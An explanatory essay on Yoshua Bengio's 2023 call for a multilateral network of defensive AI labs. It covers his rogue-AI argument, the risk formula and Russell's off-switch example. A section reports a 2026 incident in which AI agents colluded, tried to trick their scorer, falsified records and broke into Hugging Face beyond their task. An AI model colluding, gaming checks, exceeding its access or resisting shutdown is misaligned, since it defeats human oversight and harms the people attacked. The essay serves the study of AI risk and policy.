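# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 call for a humanity defense organization

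## The interview and the change of mind behind it

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 he became one of the best-known scientists to warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

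The phrase "humanity defense organization" comes from the headline of *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, an interview by the science writer Susan D'Agostino that ran in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2023. In its October 19 newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) said their conversation covered sensational news coverage of AI, subjects that people in the field treat as off limits, and the reasons leading scientists are divided over the danger. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, Bengio feared that AI would develop faster than governments could regulate it, and that a few companies would gain economic dominance and perhaps political control. He thought an organization to defend humanity could reduce these risks. He told D'Agostino that regulation could lower the probability of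 a catastrophe, make it smaller, or "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen".

That modest claim for regulation allows for a second line of defense, which Bengio had described a month earlier in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy. He wanted several democracies to fund independent nonprofit laboratories devoted solely to protecting humanity from "rogue AIs".

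### Misalignment, loss of control and agency

Misalignment is a gap between what people intend and what an AI system pursues. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, explained it to a US Senate subcommittee by comparing it to a problem with contracts. A company that hires another cannot list every circumstance in advance, so the contractor can follow the wording of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. Giving an AI system a goal is much like writing such a contract. The system may optimize the goal as written even if it correctly models what its designers meant.

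Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment can lead to it because most goals are easier for a system to reach if it stays switched on. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a 2019 online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a toy example. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off with probability *p*, but the agent has a button that disables the human. Pressing the button raises the agent's chance of delivering the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1, so pressing is the best policy for any *p* above zero, even though nobody programmed in a survival instinct.

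The result assumes that the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that a real robot that harmed people would risk retaliation. LeCun thought designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, just as they would to build cars without brakes. Russell answered that companies already build powerful systems around the wrong objective. Facebook, for example, had maximized clicks and later had to stop.

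Agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world, makes such a conflict possible. ChatGPT had very little of it in early 2023. In an interview with David Remnick for WNYC Studios, Bengio pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that made the chatbot pursue goals by giving it the right instructions, without retraining the model. A company could therefore release a fairly passive system, and outsiders could turn it into an agent within months.

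### The argument of "How Rogue AIs may Arise"

In May, Bengio (2023) assembled these ideas into a formal argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity.

Bengio began with the hypothesis that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are themselves biological machines. Anyone who rejects this, he argued, must believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on the material that does the computing. He then supposed that a computer with human learning abilities would generally surpass people, because copies of a program can run on many machines and pool what each has learned, and a computer can read the whole internet. He granted that evolution has given brains useful learning tricks that AI lacks, but evolution was limited to about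 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips draws around a million watts.

From these two hypotheses he drew three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, already produces goal-directed systems of lesser ability.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Told to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, if its instructions did not make clear what counts as harm.
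3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment.

Bengio was careful to say that all of this concerns what could happen. He also acknowledged that the claim about goals that omit human welfare follows almost directly from his definitions. The argument's force comes from the idea that machines will overtake people, and from the ways a possible rogue AI might become an actual one.

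Malicious people are the fastest route to a rogue AI. Once the method is public, a single person with the skills and a wish to kill is enough. A rogue AI might need only software and rented computers, whereas a nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Bengio took little comfort from companies' restrictions on their chatbots, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's within a few months.

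Rogue AIs could also arise by accident, through instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they serve the goal it was given. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio paid special attention to wireheading, in which a system finds a way to secure its reward without doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it starves. A powerful AI could put securing its reward above every other instruction, including any rule against harming people. He compared this to a corporation that is supposed to make profits within the law but lobbies to change the law.

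Competition could produce the same outcome without any single bad decision. Companies and armies keep the systems that perform best, and more autonomous systems often perform better because they can act to gather information. Many small choices of this kind would steadily make AI systems more autonomous.

The malicious route is the easiest to accept because it needs no theory of how machines acquire unwanted goals. Bengio called the accidental routes less well understood. The May argument also has a gap, since it barely covers the AI systems that everyone else would have by then, which a rogue AI would have to beat too. Bengio addressed this in June in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help, but his main fear was that one developer would find an algorithmic improvement that put its system far ahead of all the others. The case for a defense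 organization depends heavily on whether progress comes in such jumps, because defenders who are far behind may be of no use.

By September Bengio was using "rogue AI" more broadly. His May post had already covered autonomous systems that someone builds to kill. His Journal of Democracy essay applied the term to any powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not people intend the outcome. This wider sense also covers AI used deliberately as a weapon, for cyberattacks, mass fraud or launching bioweapons. A body that defends against all these threats has much in common with an ordinary security service, and its opponents include terrorists as well as machines that have escaped control.

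### From decades to years

Bengio had once found such fears overblown. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he told Will Knight of MIT Technology Review that machines were still "dumb". He worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and job losses than about computers taking over.

Three years later he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but went on believing that AI research was good for society and that the existential danger was far away. His comments in the 2019 exchange are consistent with this. He said it was not clear that people could solve misalignment, though it seemed reasonable to think they eventually would, and he called for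 more research. One of LeCun's reasons for not worrying in that exchange was that a second machine could be built solely to neutralize a dangerous one. In 2023 Bengio put a similar idea at the center of his own proposal, but he said governments urgently needed to fund the work because nobody yet knew how to build such a machine safely.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio's first reaction was to look for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was impressed that it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. Its successor, GPT-4, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought furthest off, and as far as he could tell, the improvement came mostly from more computing power and training. He had also spent over two years on his own method for closing the remaining gap in reasoning, so his new forecast drew partly on his sense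 of where the research was heading, which outsiders could not easily check. He told TIME that his response to ChatGPT had been "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

In the June FAQ, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, with a 95% confidence interval. In the August post on psychology, he gave the same 5–20 year range for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. Counted from mid-2023, both forecasts run from about 2028 to 2043. The difference in confidence probably means little, since these were an expert's judgments, and he wrote in the August post that no mathematical model could settle how the technology would develop. He later made a different kind of prediction, telling Fortune (2025) that major risks from AI models could begin to appear in five to ten years.

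Bengio testified to the Senate that Hinton and LeCun had shortened their forecasts too. If so, LeCun disagreed with the other two much more about the danger than about the dates. Eleanor Pringle reported in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (2023) that LeCun was happy to regulate products but saw no point in regulating research, and that he denied that intelligence by itself creates a drive to dominate.

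Bengio's public statements of 2023 followed quickly on one another:

- **March 29:** He signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as recorded in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, explained that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier.
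- **May:** He published "How Rogue AIs may Arise" and, at the end of the month, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **June 24:** He posted the FAQ, which includes a formula for estimating the risk and an early suggestion that a safe superhuman AI might protect people from rogue ones.
- **July 25:** He asked the Senate subcommittee for investment in countermeasures, with the work spread over several secure laboratories.
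- **August 3:** Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, warned a US advisory committee that misuse of AI could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years.
- **August 12:** Bengio published the post on psychology.
- **September:** The Journal of Democracy ran his essay on the laboratories.
- **October:** The Bulletin published the interview.

### Why the conclusion came late

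Bengio's August post opens by disputing a May 31 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never said so to anyone, and that he had told the BBC the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful. But Pringle, quoting the same BBC interview on the day it appeared, had him saying "You could say I feel lost", followed by a remark about having to keep going. If that quotation is accurate, Bengio did use the word, and his denial was a little too broad. He could fairly reject only the headline's "over life's work".

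He then asked why capable colleagues with similar values disagreed so sharply. He answered in part that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing valuable work. It hurts to suspect that the work may be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or reach for a reassuring argument. He said he had done this himself, "looking the other way" after reading Russell. He also thought of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and wrote that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away again.

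This only partly explains the disagreement. Bengio admitted that people who sound the alarm have biases too, and LeCun's motives don't determine whether his argument about safeguards is right. Bengio made a better point about caution. He cited the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were weighing whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it. Scientists should avoid claims that the evidence can't support, but people making decisions may need to act on a possibility that is far from proven.

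Three years later, Bengio judged himself more severely in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. The AI news site Transformer published it on October 8, 2026, as *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). In it, he wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved, and wondered whether the world would be better off if he and others had listened sooner.

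The 2023 post puts more weight than the letter on arguments that had seemed sound at the time, above all that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that the systems in Bengio's laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone. It also describes a concern that grew slowly over the winter and spring, whereas the letter describes a single moment, the release of ChatGPT, when he felt he had no choice. The post is the safer guide to the sequence of events because he wrote it within months of them. The two accounts are closer on motive, and the 2019 exchange suggests that the letter is somewhat hard on him. In that exchange he publicly pressed LeCun to answer Russell's argument, though he did not change his own research program.

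The people he was addressing had also changed. In 2023 he wrote about researchers who could not bring themselves to believe in the danger. The 2026 letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic, on colleagues who thought there was a decent chance of things spiraling out of control but kept working because they took the race for granted.

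## Why Bengio wanted defenses as well as regulation

### The case for a Plan B

Bengio supported regulation but did not expect it to be enough. In the Journal of Democracy, he wrote that humanity also needs a "Plan B" and gave two reasons.

One reason Bengio gave is that regulation will have gaps. Some countries will have weak AI laws or none. Companies and armies under competitive pressure may cut corners on safety, terrorists and criminal gangs will ignore the rules, and other people will break them through carelessness. Lawmakers may also act too late or write poor rules, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure how dangerous an AI system is.

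His other reason was the size of the stakes. Even if regulation made a rogue AI very unlikely, he wrote, "the tiniest probability" of a nuclear war or human extinction would still be unacceptable. Taken literally, that is too strong, because no policy brings the probability to zero, and a laboratory that builds powerful AI for defense adds some risk of its own. Critics liken such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however weak the evidence, because the possible loss is infinite. Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that the probabilities aren't tiny. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He didn't think a poll alone could settle policy, but people routinely pay for protection against 5% risks, and a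 risk of that size is enough to justify Plan B.

Bengio wanted to build this second line of defense partly out of AI because of the attacks he had in mind. Armies of automated trolls could study individual voters online and persuade each one. Millions of computer viruses could attack in a coordinated way that no human team could plan, whereas he noted in the FAQ that existing defenses are designed for a single piece of code written by a person. AI might also help someone design a bioweapon. He wrote that it seems logical to use "assistance that also surpasses human intelligence" against an enemy smarter than people.

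Some countermeasures do not need help from AI. In the FAQ, Bengio suggested making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted human. Such a rule acts at a physical bottleneck, where an attacker's intelligence matters less. Attacks that rely entirely on software or persuasion have no obvious bottleneck, so the case for using AI to defend against them is much stronger.

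### The formula

In the June FAQ, Bengio broke the risk into four statements and invited experts to put a probability on each, assuming no relevant change in regulation. He used "superhuman" to mean better than people at a vast array of tasks.

- **PA** is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **PB** is the probability that, if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
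- **PC** is the probability that, again if such an AI is affordable, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **PD** is the probability that existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives and someone misuses it or loses control of it.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

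PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that nobody misuses the AI and nobody sets it up badly. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that someone misuses the AI or sets it up badly. Bengio called the result approximate and advised averaging it over a range of expert answers.

For illustration, suppose PA, PB and PC are each 0.5 and PD is 0.6. The chance of misuse or a dangerous mistake is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.4, or 15%. If better defenses raise PD to 0.9, the risk falls to 3.75%. The formula treats misuse and mistakes as independent. If they always occurred together, the initial risk would be 10%.

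Countermeasures affect PD. Bengio's statement covers only existing defenses, so the research is meant to add better ones. Limits on access mainly affect PB and PC, because fewer people could misuse or mishandle a superhuman AI. Bengio wrote that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much. That is roughly true in the example if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble and acts independently.

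| Illustrative case | PB and PC (each) | PD | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Better defenses | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.75% |
| Access cut by a factor of 1,000 | about 0.0007 | 0.6 | about 0.03% |
| Ten attacks, each stopped with probability 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.35 | about 24% |

On these numbers, access limits do far better than defenses, but the numbers assume that all users are equally dangerous. A law that keeps out 999 careful companies but misses one terrorist group cuts access by a factor of 1,000 and barely changes PB, so defenses, the Plan B, matter most against the people the law fails to reach.

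But defenses also have a serious limit, as the last row of the table shows. PD is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and a world with widely available superhuman AI might face many attacks. If defenders stop each of ten separate attacks with probability 0.9, they stop all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. To bring PD back to 0.9, they would have to stop each attack about 99% of the time. Defenders might learn from the early attacks, though a capable attacker would also keep probing for weak points. Access limits reduce the number of attacks, which is the best reason for wanting both policies.

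### Objections to fighting AI with AI

Bengio acknowledged in the Journal of Democracy essay that a defensive AI strong enough to beat a rogue one would be very dangerous if it were misaligned itself. Nobody knew how to build an AI that was guaranteed to be safe, and the operators of a defensive system might lose control of it or have it taken from them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, summarized Bengio's May argument in its newsletter. A reader commented that a defensive AI has to be aligned and safe, which limits it in ways that don't limit a rogue one, and asked why anyone should expect developers to build it sooner and keep it ahead.

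Bengio proposed funding the research urgently and spreading it over several laboratories, so that a rogue AI from one would face good AIs of similar strength from the others. This is a reason to start the work, but it gives little assurance that the work will succeed. In the example above, better defenses reduce the risk by 11.25 percentage points, so a defensive program is worthwhile only if it adds less risk than that by creating dangerous systems itself. Nobody can estimate either quantity well. Alignment research would also lower PC directly if developers used it, so it could help even if no defensive AI were ever deployed.

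Speed is a more awkward problem. Bengio's main fear in 2023 was that one developer would jump far ahead of everyone else, and in the 2024 post he explained how this could happen. An AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, working without rest, perhaps all inside a single company. These copies would build better AI researchers, and the company might go from human-level AI to something far beyond it in months, possibly without defenders elsewhere knowing.

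His first answer was that the defensive laboratories would keep their methods and advances secret, while the makers of a rogue AI would probably be working from published research, with less money and fewer top scientists. That is plausible for a criminal gang but much less so for a leading AI company. His second answer, for the strongest developers, was control from the outset, so Plan B depends on much of Plan A. He wanted international organizations to build the most powerful systems under rigorous procedures, with a committee rather than one person deciding what to ask a new system in its first tests.

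In the 2019 exchange, LeCun had argued that people could build a second machine solely to neutralize a dangerous one, and he publicly disagreed with both of the statements on AI risk that Bengio signed in 2023. Another reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter made a broader version of LeCun's argument, objecting that Bengio's May post didn't account for the fact that a rogue AI would also have to beat everyone else's AIs. The commenter said this was the most common objection among skeptics who accepted that human-level AI was possible. The objection also applies to the FAQ's formula, because PD counts only existing defenses. It leaves out any better AI helpers that people would have by the time a rogue AI appeared, so it may overstate the danger.

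In the 2024 post Bengio answered a popular form of this argument, which he attributed to "some" people without naming LeCun. It holds that if everyone had a human-level AI, the good AIs would beat the bad ones because there are more good people. Bengio replied that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that a majority of good AIs could still lose if attacking is easier than defending. An attacker chooses the weapon, so a rogue AI could develop a pathogen quietly and release it all at once, and people would be dying while the defenders looked for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease may infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

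This is a good reply to the claim that numbers guarantee safety, but it also counts against Bengio's own proposal. Like LeCun's second machine, a defensive AI may be too late if it starts work after an epidemic has begun. For biological attacks, at least, defenders would need screening, detection and treatments ready beforehand. Bengio accepted that countermeasures might not come in time and said people should try anyway. Elsewhere in the post, discussing treaties and controls on AI chips, he called for "defense in depth", meaning many layers of protection, because any one can fail.

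### The Hugging Face break-in

A partial test came in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws when run with fewer safeguards than its public products have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed much of what happened. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization.

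OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating but mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

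The episode is strong evidence for the accidental route to rogue AI that Bengio described in 2023, in which a system adopts harmful intermediate goals to reach an ordinary one. No person ordered the attack. METR found agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded it.

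The incident was still a long way from a rogue AI in Bengio's sense, since the agents were trying to pass a test and did limited damage. In a short summary of the full report, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", even though they tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the two investigators from METR, was more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she judged that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expected that within six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her percentage is an impression, but she made a strong argument that the agents could easily have hidden their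 activities better if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that a future group might do so.

The investigators mainly studied July 7–13 and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The victims' account is more relevant to Plan B because it shows that ordinary AI tools, with no guarantee of alignment, were already useful for defense. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. It found that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign that they had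 tampered with the public models.

Hugging Face also ran into a problem that Bengio's 2023 proposal had not dealt with. The company first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers instead. Restrictions on AI can therefore hamper defenders as well as attackers, at least when nobody has arranged access for defenders in advance.

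The defense was also late. The intruders moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend before the company shut them out. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using an improvised message board, but the people leading the response to a related security problem in early July did not know its significance. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public. The main attacker was an unreleased model at a leading company, whereas Bengio expected that rogue AIs would probably come from published research. Hugging Face's partial success is weak evidence about PD for an attacker that is smarter than people and wants to stay hidden.

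Bengio took the summer's events as a warning. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on September 23, he described agents taking actions that would be crimes if a human took them. That month he also told a meeting on AI safety at UN headquarters that if AI keeps getting more capable and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be "smart enough to go through our defenses". The Manila Times covered the meeting in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.

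In his formula, PD would fall toward zero as attackers improved. Bengio told the meeting that cybersecurity and human monitoring were still necessary, but that an AI might get around them by persuading someone to help it. In 2023 he had proposed defenses in case regulation failed. By 2026 he was saying that the defenses would also fail without alignment, a problem he told the meeting he believed researchers could solve.

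## A network of independent laboratories in several democracies

Bengio warned in the Journal of Democracy that licenses and limits on open release could give too much power to the people who control the few laboratories left with the most dangerous systems. His risk formula leaves out this danger. Defensive AI increases it because such AI has to be stronger than any rogue developer's system. Bengio therefore needed an institution that could build defensive AI without letting anyone use it to dominate everyone else.

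Bengio proposed a defense network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. He kept it separate from regulation, which sets rules for everyone who develops AI and which he wanted other institutions with a wider membership to handle. Although the network would have to build powerful AI to do its job, it also differs from a joint project to build such AI for its members' own use.

### From the Senate to the Journal of Democracy

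In July 2023, Bengio asked the Senate subcommittee to fund several secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. He argued that one research center would probably be less efficient than several teams with independent, diverse ideas, and that spreading the laboratories over several countries would make the effort more robust. Auditors could check the laboratories against safety rules set by the participating governments and the international community. Separately, he called for a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would standardize access to AI and safety restrictions worldwide.

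Nine days later, in his statement to the US advisory committee NAIAC, Bengio proposed different partners for regulation and for the laboratories. He wanted regulation to start with an agreement between the United States and China on standards for managing AI risks. The two would also promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or to destabilize each other's government or economy. Other countries would then join. For the laboratories, he wanted a coalition of like-minded countries, "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The laboratories would work much like academic ones, but with classified research and enough money for expensive computers and top researchers.

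Bengio had already submitted the Journal of Democracy essay by then. The published version includes the full design but names no members. That was probably wise, since a group of intelligence partners would have made it harder to present the laboratories as independent.

### How the network would work

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short post announcing the essay, Bengio wrote that the plan "hinges on" avoiding a single point of failure and too much concentrated power, and on having strong governance with an international and democratic mandate. Most of the essay's details follow from these aims.

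Each laboratory's only mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. Bengio granted that a company could raise money faster, but its investors would want a growing share of the market. The company would have reason to hide discoveries from competitors and take more risks. For example, an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

Governments would provide most of the money without owning the laboratories. Bengio feared that a government in control of a laboratory would use its AI for military or economic advantage, or against political opponents at home, so he wanted several democracies to negotiate the funding. The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance, because he thought doing so would start an arms race and make safety a lower priority.

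The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it from everyone else. A rogue AI could read anything on the internet, so publishing defenses would help it plan around them. If the laboratories found safe uses in medicine or climate work, however, they would pass them to universities and companies, and Bengio expected that they should also share some safety methods with every country.

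The laboratories would work closely with national security agencies, which could explain the threats and put the defenses into use. Computer viruses and diseases cross borders, so several governments might need to deploy a defense at the same time.

An umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories, set their governance and safety standards, and perhaps pool computers and some of the funding. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets safety rules for all countries, including nondemocratic ones. Bengio wanted a link to an institution such as the UN to keep a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of the Global South.

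Bengio wanted to limit the network to democracies because authoritarian governments tend to put their own survival first and lack people who can check a leader's mistakes. He compared a dictator to a machine-learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, and democratic decisions to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all the plausible interpretations. The comparison overrates democracies, whose governments also make confident mistakes. His argument for including several democracies is better, because it assumes that any one of them might fail.

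### If one laboratory produces a rogue AI

If a laboratory far ahead of the rest lost control of its best system, or someone there deliberately gave it a harmful goal, the rogue AI would be the most powerful system in the world. But if the laboratories had been sharing their progress, the others would have systems at least as capable, and the rogue AI would face several good AIs. Bengio applied the same reasoning to politics. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the remaining members would have comparable AI and could maintain a balance of power.

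The network could make a rogue AI more likely. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of producing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. The chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The network would therefore have more accidents, but there would almost always be a laboratory left to respond. That is worthwhile only if the response works and comes in time, which it might not against a pathogen.

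Sharing also makes the laboratories' failures less independent. The laboratories would exchange safety methods and advances in AI capabilities, so a hidden flaw in one training method could spread to all of them. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that turns every laboratory's AI rogue, the chance that all five fail is at least 1%, more than 30,000 times the figure above. In the Hugging Face attack, similar systems went wrong together, though those agents all came from one company, and AIs from separate laboratories might be less likely to do so.

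As a safeguard, Bengio proposed that the laboratories pursue different approaches. That would help, but they also need to copy one another's advances to stay equally strong, and he did not say how to balance the two. The laboratories could share warnings and test results immediately while some keep using different training methods, although this would let some fall behind.

Secrecy helps less here too, because a rogue AI that came from inside the network might already know the defenses.

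### What the safeguards leave open

Secrecy would keep out most of the researchers who might notice a mistake. To address this, Bengio proposed combining audits and common standards with a separate program of open research on AI safety. Auditors with security clearances could catch a laboratory breaking the rules, but a small group is a poor substitute for a research field trying to find flaws. Bengio also did not settle who would appoint the auditors or whether they could stop a dangerous experiment.

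The ban on seeking military dominance is hard to enforce. A laboratory that learns to stop millions of coordinated computer viruses will also learn a lot about how to make them. It would then hand its tools to national security agencies, some of which also carry out attacks. A government could misuse the laboratory's work without interfering with the laboratory itself. Joint funding gives the other members some leverage, but much less over a country that provides most of the money. Bengio called for governance mechanisms that could enforce the ban, but he did not describe the penalties.

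China might see the network as a rival alliance building secret AI, even if its members said their work was defensive. Talks with China, a global standards body and shared safety methods would all help, but none of them would let outsiders confirm that the laboratories were keeping their promise. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. He suggested building checks into computer hardware and using bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Until such checks work, a network limited to democracies could encourage the arms race that its rules are meant to prevent. This is the most serious objection to the 2023 design, and the best part of Bengio's answer was his decision to put talks with China first.

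### One laboratory instead of many

In the same month as the Bulletin interview, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed almost the opposite arrangement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would block larger training runs, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to cooperate.

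Researchers would work in a heavily guarded facility cut off from the internet. They would first try to build systems that they could prove safe and that were as capable as existing models. They would then make these systems more capable only gradually, and would stop if they could not prove them safe.

| | Defense network | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Prepare defenses in case regulation fails | Develop advanced AI while banning it elsewhere |
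| Members | Several democracies | Possibly led by the US and China, with all countries able to join |
| Protection against a rogue AI | Other laboratories have AI of similar strength | Safe design, tight security and a worldwide ban |
| Most dangerous failure | A flaw shared by every laboratory | Loss of control at the only facility |

MAGIC combines regulation with joint development. If it worked, there would be no outside developer to defend against, and including China would ease the fear of a rival bloc. But the plan would depend on a single facility and a ban that might not last, whereas Bengio's Plan B is meant for when the rules fail. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that better algorithms could let developers build powerful models with less computing power, so members might have to keep lowering the limit on it. They also set aside whether such a ban is politically possible.

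The two designs are closer than they first appear. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that centralizing research could slow innovation, and cited Bengio when they suggested fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, though they noted that this would complicate security and control. Even so, combining several laboratories with a ban elsewhere seems better than either proposal alone. The ban would reduce the number of possible attackers, and the other laboratories could respond if one failed.

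### From defense to joint development

By October 2024, Bengio was applying the network idea to the question of what kind of organization should develop AGI and even more capable systems. In the paper that discussed treaty verification, he again suggested nonprofit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance. This was a natural step, since a network that must match the strongest rogue AI has to develop very advanced AI anyway. But AGI developed for the public good has many more uses than defense, and many more people will want a say in how it is used.

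Bengio's model was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the IAEA as an outside authority. He mistakenly described both as nongovernmental, but governments belong to both and control their governing bodies. CERN is a good precedent for countries sharing the cost of a laboratory, but a weaker guide to whether a laboratory they fund can remain independent of them.

The idea of joint development became much more detailed in November 2025, when Bengio and 28 coauthors proposed a partnership of "AI bridge powers". Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), used the term for countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but cannot stay at the forefront alone. They estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They warned that other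 countries would have to depend on American or Chinese AI, or limit their use of it and fall behind. A month earlier, Hemmadi (2025) had reported in The Logic that Bengio wanted Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies to avoid domination by the United States, China and their technology companies.

The partnership's members would share the costs of a few core facilities and receive licenses to use the resulting models. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolated these figures from past growth rates and advise caution in using them. The figures still give some idea of what equal strength would cost, which the 2023 essay did not budget for. They may also explain why the partnership would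 have fewer core facilities than members. Five fully independent laboratories might each need their own cluster, so protecting against a single point of failure could be very expensive.

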